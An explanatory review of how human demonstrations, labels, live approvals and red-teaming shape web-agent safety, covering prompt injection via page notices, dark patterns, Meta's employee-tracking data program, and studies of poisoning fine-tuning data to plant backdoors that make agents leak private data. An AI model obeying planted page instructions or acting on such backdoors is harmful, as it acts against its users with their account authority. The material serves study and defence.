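# Human demonstrations and feedback in training and testing web agents for safety

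## What web agents do and where human judgement enters

A web agent is a language model that completes tasks on websites for a user. The user writes a request in ordinary language, such as "buy the best-reviewed water bottle in this shop", and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, count a system as a web agent only if it can interact with websites. A chatbot that fetches a shop's page and summarises it does not qualify, because it cannot put anything in the cart. OpenAI released an early commercial web agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven browsers with built-in assistants and found that some can operate pages on request while others apparently cannot.

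People shape and check the behaviour of web agents by demonstrating tasks, labelling what an agent has done, approving or correcting it while it works, and deliberately attacking it. How much these methods improve safety depends on how the agent takes in a page and acts on it.

### The loop

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe a cycle that web agents have in common. The agent observes the current page, chooses one action in the light of that observation and the user's goal, and applies the action to the live page, which may then load a new page, open a dialog or submit data. After that the agent observes again. The loop ends when the task is complete, when the agent can make no progress, or when it decides to stop. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, write one step of it as

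*a*ₜ ~ *E*( · | *g*, *o*₀ … *o*ₜ, *a*₀ … *a*ₜ₋₁),

where the agent *E* samples its next action *a*ₜ given the goal *g*, every page observation *o* so far, and its own earlier actions. The goal and the pages sit side by side in that bracket, which turns out to matter a good deal.

Many agents observe a page as text through its accessibility tree, an outline that browsers already produce for software that assists people with disabilities. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) shows a numbered outline from a shop's administration site, in which item 4 is a link labelled "CUSTOMERS" and item 14 is a button labelled "Reload Data". To open the customer list, an agent selects a click on item 4. Other agents work from screenshots and point at pixel coordinates. The agent in *WebFovea* (2026) receives the five most recent screenshots and a written history of its earlier thoughts and actions, but no outline.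 Many systems combine the two formats. At each step, the agents in *ANGLER* (2026) receive the task, the page's address, their previous action, the outline and a screenshot. They choose among ten types of action and cannot open new tabs or leave the website. The format affects what information an agent has at a given moment. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that a screenshot agent may have to scroll to find a button that a text outline already lists.

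The model controls the browser only through surrounding software, which reads the model's decision, performs it on the page and returns the result. If that software also saves these decisions and results, it produces a trajectory, the step-by-step record of one attempt at a task.

### Why the agent cannot ignore the page

Hashmi and colleagues explain that an agent cannot be made safe by having it obey the user and disregard the page's content, because the page also holds the values and controls that the task needs. The trustworthy parts of a page are also not cleanly separated from the rest. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single page often mixes the site's own buttons with product reviews, forum posts and advertisements, and that an agent summarising reviews has to read what strangers wrote. All of this content enters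 the same history as the user's request. According to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), the agent has no reliable way to treat the request as instruction and the page as mere data, so either can determine its next action. The agent often works inside the user's logged-in accounts, where anyone whose text steers it acts with the user's authority.

Chow and colleagues built an agent, Baya, that partly resists instructions planted in web pages by writing a complete program for the task before it sees any live page. Page content can then supply values or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add operations. On WASP, a benchmark of such planted instructions, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Baya and 25.5% of the time against an ordinary looping agent that used the browser. Baya also completed more of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, 77.8% against 55.1%. However,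 the researchers had to build a trusted interface by hand for each website, and Baya cannot handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says". An earlier analysis that they cite found no such request among the tasks of WebArena, a widely used set of test websites, though that may reflect the benchmark more than what people want from an agent. Because Baya still takes its data from the page, planted text can also sway which product it buys, a problem that Chow and colleagues leave outside their scope.

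### Three safety demands

Suppose an employee asks an agent to update a customer's record using entries shown on the page. The form has fields for the new values, a submit button, and a "Reset all" button that the task does not require. While the agent is filling in the fields, a notice appears on the page with an instruction to press "Reset all".

The case joins two details from Hashmi and colleagues, who mention updating a customer record as a typical job for a web agent and who, in one of their test tasks, forbade the "Reset all" button and let an attacker place a notice of this kind. The small model they started from clicked the button right after the notice appeared. (A second language model simulated the pages, so this was not a live website.)

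A click on "Reset all" can be wrong for different reasons. If there was no notice and the agent misread the form, the click is a side effect, a harmful change that nobody requested on a page not designed to cause harm. If the user is a disgruntled employee who wants to delete the customer's data, the click does what the user asked, but the agent should have declined. If the notice prompted the click, the user and the request are innocent and the page is malicious.

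OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for that agent, divides the risks in the same way, according to whether the model, the user or the website is "misaligned". It also shows that each demand needs its own test:

- **Side effects.** OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, among them an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.
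- **Harmful requests.** Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities in an internal test. Refusing more is not always better, so OpenAI also counts refusals of acceptable requests. In May 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of Operator built on its newer o3 model refused 100% of the illicit requests while its rate of mistaken refusals fell from 30% to 13%.
- **Hostile pages.** On 31 scenarios with planted instructions, the finished Operator was susceptible in 23%, against 62% without any mitigation. OpenAI had picked scenarios that had worked on older versions of the model, so neither figure estimates how often an agent would fail on the open web.

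These figures are for 2025 systems and measure almost entirely different things. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests by examining the request, but in the customer-record case the request is harmless. Filling in forms correctly on honest pages does not show how a model would handle a dishonest one. On hostile pages, the agent should also finish the authorised task whenever that remains possible, which Hashmi and colleagues call task-preserving robustness. An agent that gives up at every odd notice avoids pressing "Reset all" but also fails to update the record.

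### Prompt injection and dark patterns

The notice in the example is a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term for instructions planted in outside material, such as a web page or an email, to make the model do something its user never requested. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds that the instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and compares prompt injection to phishing. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe it as the agent mistaking data for an instruction. Researchers call an injection indirect when it arrives through a page, an email or a document, and direct when the attacker alters the user's own input. The indirect kind is the main concern for web agents.

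Early attacks could be as simple as an instruction to visiting AI agents placed in a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI writes that models that had not encountered such instructions in training would often follow them. Newer attacks are more like the false stories con artists tell office workers. They are harder to filter because the filter must detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

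A dark pattern contains no instruction to the agent at all. It is an interface designed to steer people into choices they did not intend, such as a large blue button for a free trial that later charges the card, beside a tiny "x" to close the offer. Ersoy and colleagues use a standard scheme of five families:

- obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be;
- sneaking, which hides or delays information that would change the user's mind;
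- interface interference, which favours some options through layout;
- forced action, which demands an extra step before the user may continue;
- social engineering, which presents options or information so as to make a particular action more likely.

In the customer-record form, a dark pattern might be a bright "Reset all" button in the spot where people expect to find "Submit".

Dark patterns are common in ordinary commerce. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies abroad, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. In their own experiments, six agents running on three language models fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average, and the agents that were best at completing tasks were the most vulnerable. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini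 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the 41% figure applies to agents of early 2025. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that even agents whose written reasoning mentioned the manipulation often went on with the task instead of protecting the user, a failure that better detection of deception would not fix.

Injections and dark patterns also differ in who creates them. An injection usually comes from an outsider, such as a reviewer or an advertiser, so Chow and colleagues assume that the website's operator is honest. A dark pattern, however, often comes from the operator. A defence that assumes an honest operator may therefore stop injections but not dark patterns.

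### Four human signals

**Demonstrations.** A person carries out an assigned task by hand in a normal browser. Software records each action and the state of the page, and this record is called a trajectory. Developers use demonstrations mostly for training, where the model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action (behaviour cloning). They sometimes also use them for evaluation, as a reference to compare with an agent's run. OpenAI says that Operator's training data included recordings of human trainers demonstrating how to solve tasks on a computer.

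**Labels** are judgements that a reviewer records about what an agent did, or about a single action it proposes, such as whether it was correct, harmful or easy to undo. They are used in evaluation and in training, where they serve as a reward or as examples for a separate model that spots trouble. Labels can considerably change the meaning of an automatic score. For example, the 23% in OpenAI's injection test represents about seven of 31 scenarios. A manual review found only one of those seven truly concerning, and a separate monitoring system caught it.

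**Approvals and corrections.** Approvals and corrections come from the user during a live task. In the setting that Tang and colleagues studied, the user watches the agent and can approve a step, veto it, or take over and then let the agent resume. The immediate purpose is to stop a bad action before it takes effect. A developer who records the proposed step, the user's decision, and whatever the user did instead can later use that record for training and evaluation. Stopping bad actions this way depends heavily on whether the agent asks for confirmation. On 607 test tasks that involved risky actions, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that called for it.

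**Attacks.** A red-teamer attacks the system with its developer's consent, playing the part of a hostile website. The red-teamer plants content, sees how the agent responds, and can then try something different. The record pairs each attempt with the agent's behaviour. Developers use these attacks to evaluate agents and, increasingly, to train them (adversarial training). For Operator, OpenAI recruited external red-teamers from twenty countries. They were told to avoid real damage, so some built mock websites and emails. OpenAI concedes that their findings may therefore not capture the worst case.

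Applied to the moment when the notice appears, the four signals leave very different records:

| Signal | What happens | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The demonstrator updates the record on an ordinary day, when there is no notice | The field values and the click on "Submit"; "Reset all" is one more button that nobody pressed |
| Label | A reviewer reads the agent's run afterwards and finds the click on "Reset all" | A mark of "harmful, not requested" on that step or on the whole run |
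| Approval or correction | The agent asks whether to press "Reset all"; the user declines and sends it back to the form | The proposed click, the refusal and the correction, or nothing if the agent did not ask |
| Attack | A red-teamer writes the notice and watches what the agent does next | The notice, the agent's response, and any further attempts |

A demonstrator might come across such a notice by chance and ignore it. The recording would then contain the same actions as on an ordinary day, field values and a click on "Submit", with no sign of whether the person had judged the notice to be a trick or had not seen it. A reviewer's label can also leave the cause of an action unclear. "Pressed Reset all, not requested" could describe an agent that misread the form or one that followed the notice's instructions. These failures need different fixes, so the reviewer has to record the cause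 as well as the verdict. The red-teamer already knows the cause because they wrote the notice.

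## How demonstrations are recorded

A demonstration of the customer-record task is first captured as a video of someone's screen and a stream of mouse and keyboard signals. Software then has to reduce these to steps that a model can learn from, such as entering a field value or clicking "Submit". *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of doing this from start to finish. The project supplies open data, software and models for computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as well as websites. Nearly half of its recorded data involves web applications.

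### From screen video to training steps

The project's recording program, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background on the annotators' (the people who demonstrate tasks) own computers. Annotators choose from a list of around 200 popular applications and websites and come up with tasks that suit what they know. While they work, the program captures screen video, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, the outline that many web agents read. A browser plug-in also saves the HTML of the sites they visit. Afterwards, annotators can replay each step, edit the recording, describe the goal and upload the result. The data stays on their computers until they upload it.

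A typical task produces thousands of low-level signals, far too many to train on efficiently. AgentNet Tool compresses them with a set of rules:

- A run of key presses becomes one piece of text, so typing a surname into a form counts as a single action.
- A combination such as Ctrl+C becomes one "hotkey" action.
- Repeated scrolling in one direction becomes one scroll with the total distance.
- The mouse movement before a click or drag shrinks to its start and end points.

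Each remaining action then needs a picture of the screen as it was when the person chose that action. The video frame from the instant of the click is too late, because the demonstrator has already moved the pointer onto the target, such as a form's "Submit" button. A model trained on such frames could do well by predicting a click wherever the pointer is, without reading the form. This would not work on a real task, where nobody has put the pointer on the right button beforehand.

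AgentNet Tool goes back to the moment the mouse began moving towards its target, then searches further back for the last visibly different frame. It keeps that frame, which shows the page before the mouse movement revealed the person's choice. After the final action, the tool adds one more frame, paired with an action that ends the task.

The finished trajectory has the form

(*I*, ⟨*s*₀, *a*₀⟩, ⟨*s*₁, *a*₁⟩, … , ⟨*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ⟩),

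where *I* is the written instruction, each *s* is a state of the screen, and each *a* is the action the person took in that state. Training fits a model to *P*(*a*ᵢ | *I*, *s*₀, *a*₀, … , *s*ᵢ), the probability of the next action given the instruction and everything so far. This is almost exactly the agent's own step in the browsing loop, with a person's recorded choice in place of the agent's.

Recording a demonstration loses some information about the person. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise OpenCUA for reducing its recordings to sparse screenshots, which leave out what the screen showed between actions. Their collection keeps uncut video at 30 frames a second and logs every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond. They want this detail mainly to teach agents smooth cursor control and to build models that predict how a screen will respond, but it could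 also matter for safety. A person who moves the cursor towards a bright "Reset all" button, pauses, and then moves down to "Submit" has shown some judgement. A handful of screenshots and clicks would lose most of that detour. The full video would preserve the hesitation, though not the reason for it.

### What is in AgentNet

The resulting dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks, with about 12,000 on Windows and about 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, Gmail, WhatsApp and Photoshop. Roughly 60% of the recorded actions are clicks, and about three tasks in ten need more than one application or website. The average task takes 18.6 steps, compared with 7.3 in Mind2Web, an earlier dataset of human demonstrations on websites that has 2,350 tasks.

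The tasks are long partly because Wang and colleagues asked for more than 15 steps and rejected any task with fewer than five. They did not require every step to be correct, since a model can also learn from mistakes if a later review identifies them.

Two of the project's models were trained on 41,428 trajectories, but only about half of these are public. This is because Moonshot AI, the company that recorded the Ubuntu tasks, released only 5,000 of those tasks.

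### Paid demonstrators

Paying strangers to record web tasks is an old idea by the standards of this field. World of Bits, a research platform from 2017, already relied on crowdworkers. AgentNet used them too, but they turned out to be a minor source. Wang and colleagues give these figures for uploads before the final verification:

| Source | People | Accepted uploads | Uploads per person |
|---|---|---|---|
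| Students inside the project | 38 | 4,943 | 130 |
| Students at other universities | 135 | 5,168 | 38 |
| Prolific, a crowdwork site | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |

Crowdworkers made up almost half of the 634 annotators but contributed 5% of the recordings. More than half of the recordings came from the companies. A dataset can thus list hundreds of contributors and still mostly reflect the habits of a much smaller group who record tasks day after day. These people get quick at the software, but the figures don't show whether they treat an odd pop-up as they would on their own time.

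Annotators completed about ten tasks an hour, and the recording cost around $20,000 in total, or roughly 90 cents a task. Using a language model to write the reasoning for each step cost another 60 cents a task.

Nayak and colleagues instead asked experts to design tasks that they would perform in a real job. The experts recorded about 10,000 tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications, including the office suite LibreOffice, the accounting program GnuCash and the 3D modelling program Blender. The recordings total only 55 hours of video, an average of 20 seconds a task.

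Much of the human effort went into labelling the screens afterwards. The annotators took frames from just before a click or text entry, drew a box around every visible element, and gave each element a name or short description. GroundCUA, the part of the collection used to train agents to find things on a screen, holds 56,000 labelled screenshots with over 3.6 million elements, or about 64 per screenshot. About half of the elements also carry one of eight functional categories. A model can learn from these labels where "Reset all" is and what it is called, but not whether pressing it would be a good idea.

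### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta turned to another source of labour in April 2026, when it began recording its employees' ordinary work. Reuters reported the plan from internal memos, and Roytburg (2026) then covered it in Fortune on 21 April. The Reuters report, which also ran as iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, describes a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. It logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of US staff and took occasional screenshots. The tool covered contractors as well as permanent employees and ran on an approved list of programs and sites such as Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. It did not track phones.

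Meta explained that its models still handled things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts poorly. In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, imagined agents doing most of the work while staff directed and reviewed them, with the agents able to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Recordings of such work would include corrections as well as demonstrations, but Bosworth did not explain how the training would work.

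Employees objected at once. The top-rated comment under the announcement asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a company laptop. Staff worried that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also thought they were training their own replacements, while Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce. Meta promised to use the data only for training models and never for performance reviews. It said it had safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not specify what they would exclude.

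By late May the tool looked broader than the first announcement had suggested. Reuters reported, in a story CNA carried as *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, that MCI was drawing on more than 200 apps and websites. It would also capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff from anywhere in the world, so the data would include people who had never had the tool on their computers. Meta said it would detach the recordings from employees' identities, which also meant that it could not find or delete one person's data on request, which European law requires. A lawyer at the privacy group NOYB argued that feeding a work chat to an AI model was incompatible with the company's original purpose in collecting it.

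Meta defended MCI by saying that it focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens show. The structure of AgentNet's trajectories suggests why the two are hard to separate. A model can learn little from a click without the page that prompted it, and an agent that has learned only how to open a dropdown menu has not learned which option to choose. After analysing MCI's log files, one employee similarly concluded that the data could support a full model of how an office worker does the job. She also found that the tool collected web addresses, code changes and copied text, and stored them unencrypted. Colleagues replicated her analysis. Meta called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the specific claims.

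In June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could apply for a full exemption. By then a petition to end MCI altogether had more than 1,500 signatures, according to MyJoyOnline, which carries what appears to be the BBC's report. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo did not say how Meta would decide on exemptions. According to DIGIT, those who could apply included remote workers with bandwidth or charging problems and staff who handle sensitive material. The tool had been draining laptop batteries and, in some homes, using up a month's internet allowance within days.

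Meta paused its employee tracking program, MCI, because of a security failure. On 18 June it discovered that staff across the company could open the recorded data, and its engineers issued a fix within four hours, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*. The fix did not work, and on 22 June an engineer warned that the databases were still open. Meta announced the pause the same day. Paul and Singh's *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* lists private conversations, full AI prompts and "people & performance data" among the exposed material. Meta said it had no sign that employees had improperly accessed any of it. One employee pointed out that they and thousands of other staff had looked at tax and medical information on their work computers.

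*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled as of mid-September 2026. The petition had passed 1,800 signatures, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI returned. Kasriel made confidence in the data protection controls a condition for restarting it.

It is still unclear how useful the recordings were to Meta. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports two statements from July. A manager said the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth said the data had been more useful than expected. Both could be true if Meta only ran trials with the data, and Kasriel had said in June that the company had enough of it to judge the tool's long-term value. Meta has published no results, so MCI provides no evidence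 that recording people at work makes an agent more capable or safer.

### What the recordings leave out

AgentNet's annotators, by contrast, signed a consent form that described what the tool records and forbade them to record private or sensitive information. They could review everything before uploading it. Project members and a language model then checked each task and rejected those that contained private information. On the reviewers' scale, a typed password or bank details count as highly sensitive, while a password field left blank counts as harmless. The dataset can therefore include login pages and shopping tasks that reach the checkout, and Gmail and WhatsApp are on its list of applications. Recordings that show a real login, a payment with the annotator's own card, or someone's actual private correspondence should be rejected.

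These rules are sensible protection for annotators, but they also remove from the data many of the moments when a wrong click by an agent would do the most damage. MCI instead captured private material in bulk, with the consequences described above, but its 30-minute pause was meant to let people switch off recording for sensitive tasks. If the programme had continued, its data would have begun to develop the same gap.

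Consent also affects who takes part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data excludes people who declined once they understood the risks. People who are wary of recording software may plausibly also be wary of strange web pages. If so, the demonstrations under-represent careful users, but the project did not test this.

Abandoned tasks are scarce for a different reason. AgentNet's format allows them, since a trajectory can end with an action marked "failure", but the project encouraged long and complex workflows and set a minimum of five steps. If an annotator followed a link, saw a page demanding a card number for a free document, and closed it after three actions, the recording would be useful to a safety researcher but too short to include. Nayak and colleagues likewise asked for well-defined tasks and report the demonstrations that people completed. They also chose open-source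 desktop programs to be able to release the data freely, so the collection focuses little on commercial sites with accounts and payments.

Neither project describes showing its annotators hostile pages. Wang and colleagues specify which applications to use, how long a task should be and which private data to exclude, but they do not say what to do when a page contains a planted command or looks like a scam. Nayak and colleagues do not mention hostile pages in their account of how they chose applications and designed and recorded tasks. The reporting on MCI does not mention them either. MCI captured incoming email, so it may well have recorded some real phishing, but there is no report of anyone trying to find or mark such messages.

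Dark patterns are different because they are so common on ordinary sites. AgentNet's annotators very probably met some, and a few probably clicked where the designer wanted. If so, those clicks are in the training data as examples of how to use a website, unless a reviewer happened to notice them.

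## How demonstrations are checked, and what the checks miss

Before adding a demonstration to a training set, collectors usually check that the recording is complete and that the task ended properly. Then a second person, a language model, or both review it. Most of this effort goes into checking whether the task was completed, and much less into checking whether each step was safe.

### Completeness and the final state

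Recording software sometimes misses parts of a demonstration. Annotators for *MolmoWeb* (2026), an open web-agent project, used a Chrome extension that did not always capture screenshots in sync with their clicks. After each action, they had to wait for the page to load and the tool to take its screenshot, or take one by hand, and a warning appeared if they worked too fast. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, avoids some of these problems because its annotators choose from a fixed list of actions on numbered page elements, so there are no stray mouse movements to remove.

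A completeness check finds missing clicks and screenshots. If the software lost the click that opened the customer's record, the trajectory would jump from a list of customers to typing in a form, and a model would learn nothing sensible from it. The check cannot show whether the demonstrator opened the right customer's record. If annotators are told to slow down and they pause after every click because of the software, their pauses become weak evidence of hesitation.

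The next check is whether the task ended in the right state. In *AgentHorizon*, a benchmark made from long computer tasks that people recorded, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) point out that a script can verify the address of the final page, a record in the site's database or the contents of a file. Such scripts are hard to write when a task has several valid outcomes. Replaying the session gives more detail. On the platform behind *TEC* (2026), people answer questions by browsing the web, and the software compares each answer with the known one. After a wrong answer, they watch a replay of their own session, write down what went wrong and try again. This is a good way to understand honest mistakes, but it misses careless routes to a right answer because people review only the sessions that ended in a wrong one.

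Suppose the demonstrator in the customer-record task presses "Reset all" by accident, sees the form go blank, retypes everything and clicks "Submit". The final values are all correct, so a script that compares the database with the expected values passes the recording, and so does a reviewer who looks only at the last screenshot. But the trajectory still contains the click on "Reset all", and plain behaviour cloning trains the agent to imitate it like any other action. If the button also cleared a field that wasn't part of the task, such as a delivery note, a script that checks only the requested fields would miss that too.

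### Review by a second person

A second person can compare the whole trajectory with the instruction and catch a wrong customer, a skipped requirement or the stray click on "Reset all". The share of faulty demonstrations varies a lot between datasets. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected demonstrations for agents that operate phones. Its annotators reviewed their own recordings before uploading them, and later verification still removed 5.3%. The same human verifiers checked 20,000 recordings from an older dataset, Android in the Wild, and found that only 84% achieved the stated goal.

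Those are short tasks, averaging 9.2 steps in DigiData and 6.5 in the older set. The median task in AgentHorizon has 121 steps, and its reviewers kept only 523 of 850 recordings as correct. They had concerns about the other 327 that arbitration could not resolve, though they did not prove those recordings wrong. The annotators had written the instructions themselves, so a loss of 38% still suggests that long human demonstrations need checking about as much as agents' work does.

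When a reviewer rejects a SCUBA trajectory, a different annotator redoes it, which should keep one person's misreading from being repeated. Reviewers are less dependable on safety, partly because their instructions often cover only task success. *RealGUINoise* (2026) is an exception, since it gave the reviewers of agents' runs a list of unsafe actions and consequences for each task, along with the success criteria. It also told them to judge only by the rubric and not by their own standards, so an unlisted hazard could go unmarked.

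Reviewers also have trouble locating an error they know is there. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read failed agent runs and marked the step that caused each failure. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. People reviewing demonstrations start with less information, since they do not know whether there is an error to find.

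### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people labeling the same material independently choose the same labels. The simplest measure is the share of items they label identically. This works tolerably when the labels are evenly split, but it is nearly useless for unsafe steps because they are rare.

Take two reviewers who each read the same 1,000 steps and mark 20 of them unsafe (the numbers are invented):

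| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **A: safe** | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 970 steps, or 97%, but on only five of the 35 steps that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer handed out the same number of "unsafe" marks at random. Here *p*ₑ = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, so *κ* = (0.97 − 0.9608) / 0.0392, or about 0.23. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A reviewer who marked nothing at all as unsafe would agree with A on 98% of the steps, which is more than B manages, and would get a kappa of exactly 0.

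*CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software and operate its interface, reports both raw agreement and kappa. Two reviewers agreed on 31 of 32 trajectories (96.9%) about whether the agent had started editing before looking at the relevant behaviour. That raw agreement is practically the same as in the table, but kappa was 0.939.

When few steps are unsafe, a handful of marks can change kappa a lot. If A and B had shared ten marks instead of five, raw agreement would have risen only from 97% to 98%, but kappa would have doubled to 0.49, so the counts are worth publishing too. Kappa also can't reveal mistakes that reviewers share, such as when both overlook a planted command. In *OSReward* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 75% of 1,128 agent runs, and a further pass over part of the collection still found 18 runs with plainly wrong labels.

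### Filtering by a judge

Human review is slow, so developers increasingly hand part of it to a judge, a language model that decides whether a trajectory succeeded. Sun and colleagues tuned their judge to accept very few failures and sent only the trajectories it rejected to human annotators, who could still accept them. This recovers good demonstrations that the judge wrongly rejected, but no human reviewer checks the bad ones it accepted. Sun and colleagues report that 100% of DigiData's trajectories achieve their goal after verification, but this is nearly true by definition, because the same verification decided which trajectories stayed in the dataset.

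Judges find outright failures but seem to be worse at noticing harm done on the way to success, and AgentHorizon gives some evidence for this. Lù and colleagues asked annotators to record pairs of closely related tasks and then swapped the instructions, which produced competent recordings of slightly the wrong task. They sorted these by how often three judge models got them right. Failures to reach the main goal made up 43% of the wrong examples in the easier set but only 16% in the harder one. Cases where the goal was reached with some harm or unwanted consequence rose from 22% to 36%. One of these was a 195-step recording that included publishing changelog content the instruction had not requested, which Claude Opus 4.7 passed as a success.

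### Deliberate corruption

All of these checks were designed to catch honest mistakes rather than data poisoning, the deliberate insertion of corrupted examples into training data. Attackers often use poisoning to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. Someone who supplies demonstrations or labels is well placed to poison the data.

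Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested it at the fine-tuning stage, when a developer trains an existing model on recorded tasks. Their main experiments used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. AI agents made the recordings, but a dishonest supplier could corrupt human recordings in the same format. An attack counted as successful if the agent encountered the trigger during a task and sent private information to an outside server.

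On τ-Bench, a customer-service test in which agents call software tools, 40 poisoned samples out of roughly 4,000 had no effect. The attack succeeded in 1% of tasks with 80 poisoned samples and in 97% with 100. On the WebArena test sites, where each sample was a single recorded step, the smallest number that had any effect was 225 out of about 45,000, and the attack's success rate was 99% with 454.

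Training data can be poisoned even when its collectors are honest. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues let hostile pages take over the agent that was recording the data. This produced 1,242 poisoned samples that got past two layers of filtering by judges. A Llama model trained on the collection then followed the planted instruction in 92% of tasks, compared with 41% for the same attack without that training. People should be harder to exploit this way because they cannot obey text that is hidden from them. This is one argument for keeping human demonstrators as developers replace them with cheaper agents.

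Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger dataset mostly does not dilute the poison. They trained language models from scratch at sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

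The pattern held for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In one series of tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model. These were also chat models learning simple tricks, so the results don't establish 250 as the threshold for a web agent.

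An older study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), suggested that human feedback was harder to poison. It tested LLaMA-2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then trains to score well with the reward model. Flipping 0.5% of the choices, 212 in all, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 73.3% to 42.5% when the trigger was present. The chatbot picked up the backdoor only when about 5% of the choices were poisoned, or 3% if the attack covered a single topic or the training ran twice as long. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned choices mattered more than the number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues later found for other kinds of training. They also assumed that nobody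 checked the labels, so a careful developer might be safer than their results suggest.

Of the defences in the two 2025 studies, most failed:

| Defence | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring task success | Poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Four guard models (separate models that look for harmful content) screening the data | The best caught 7.5% of the directly poisoned web samples and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean ones; another caught 69.3% of those from hostile pages | Boisvert and colleagues |
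| A detector based on changes in the model's weights | Caught every attack, but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks | Boisvert and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks | Attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6% | Boisvert and colleagues |
| More fine-tuning on clean data | Attack success stayed above 90% in one study and fell to nearly zero in the other | Boisvert and colleagues; Souly and colleagues |
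| Examples that correct the behaviour directly | A hundred were enough to cut attack success to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo | Souly and colleagues |

The reinforcement learning result arose because the poisoned agent leaks the data and then finishes the task, so a reward for finishing does not discourage the leaking. The 69.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because more than 370 poisoned samples remained, and 225 had been enough for some effect.

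The disagreement about clean training may come from differences in how much poisoned and clean data the studies used. Boisvert and colleagues started with models trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than a real attacker could expect to slip in, and then gave them thousands of clean samples on τ-Bench. Souly and colleagues used much less poison and up to 100,000 clean examples. Neither study varied both amounts, so this explanation is a guess. The corrective examples worked with few samples, but they showed the right response to the exact misbehaviour the model had learned, which was switching into German. A developer would have to know what the backdoor does to write such examples.

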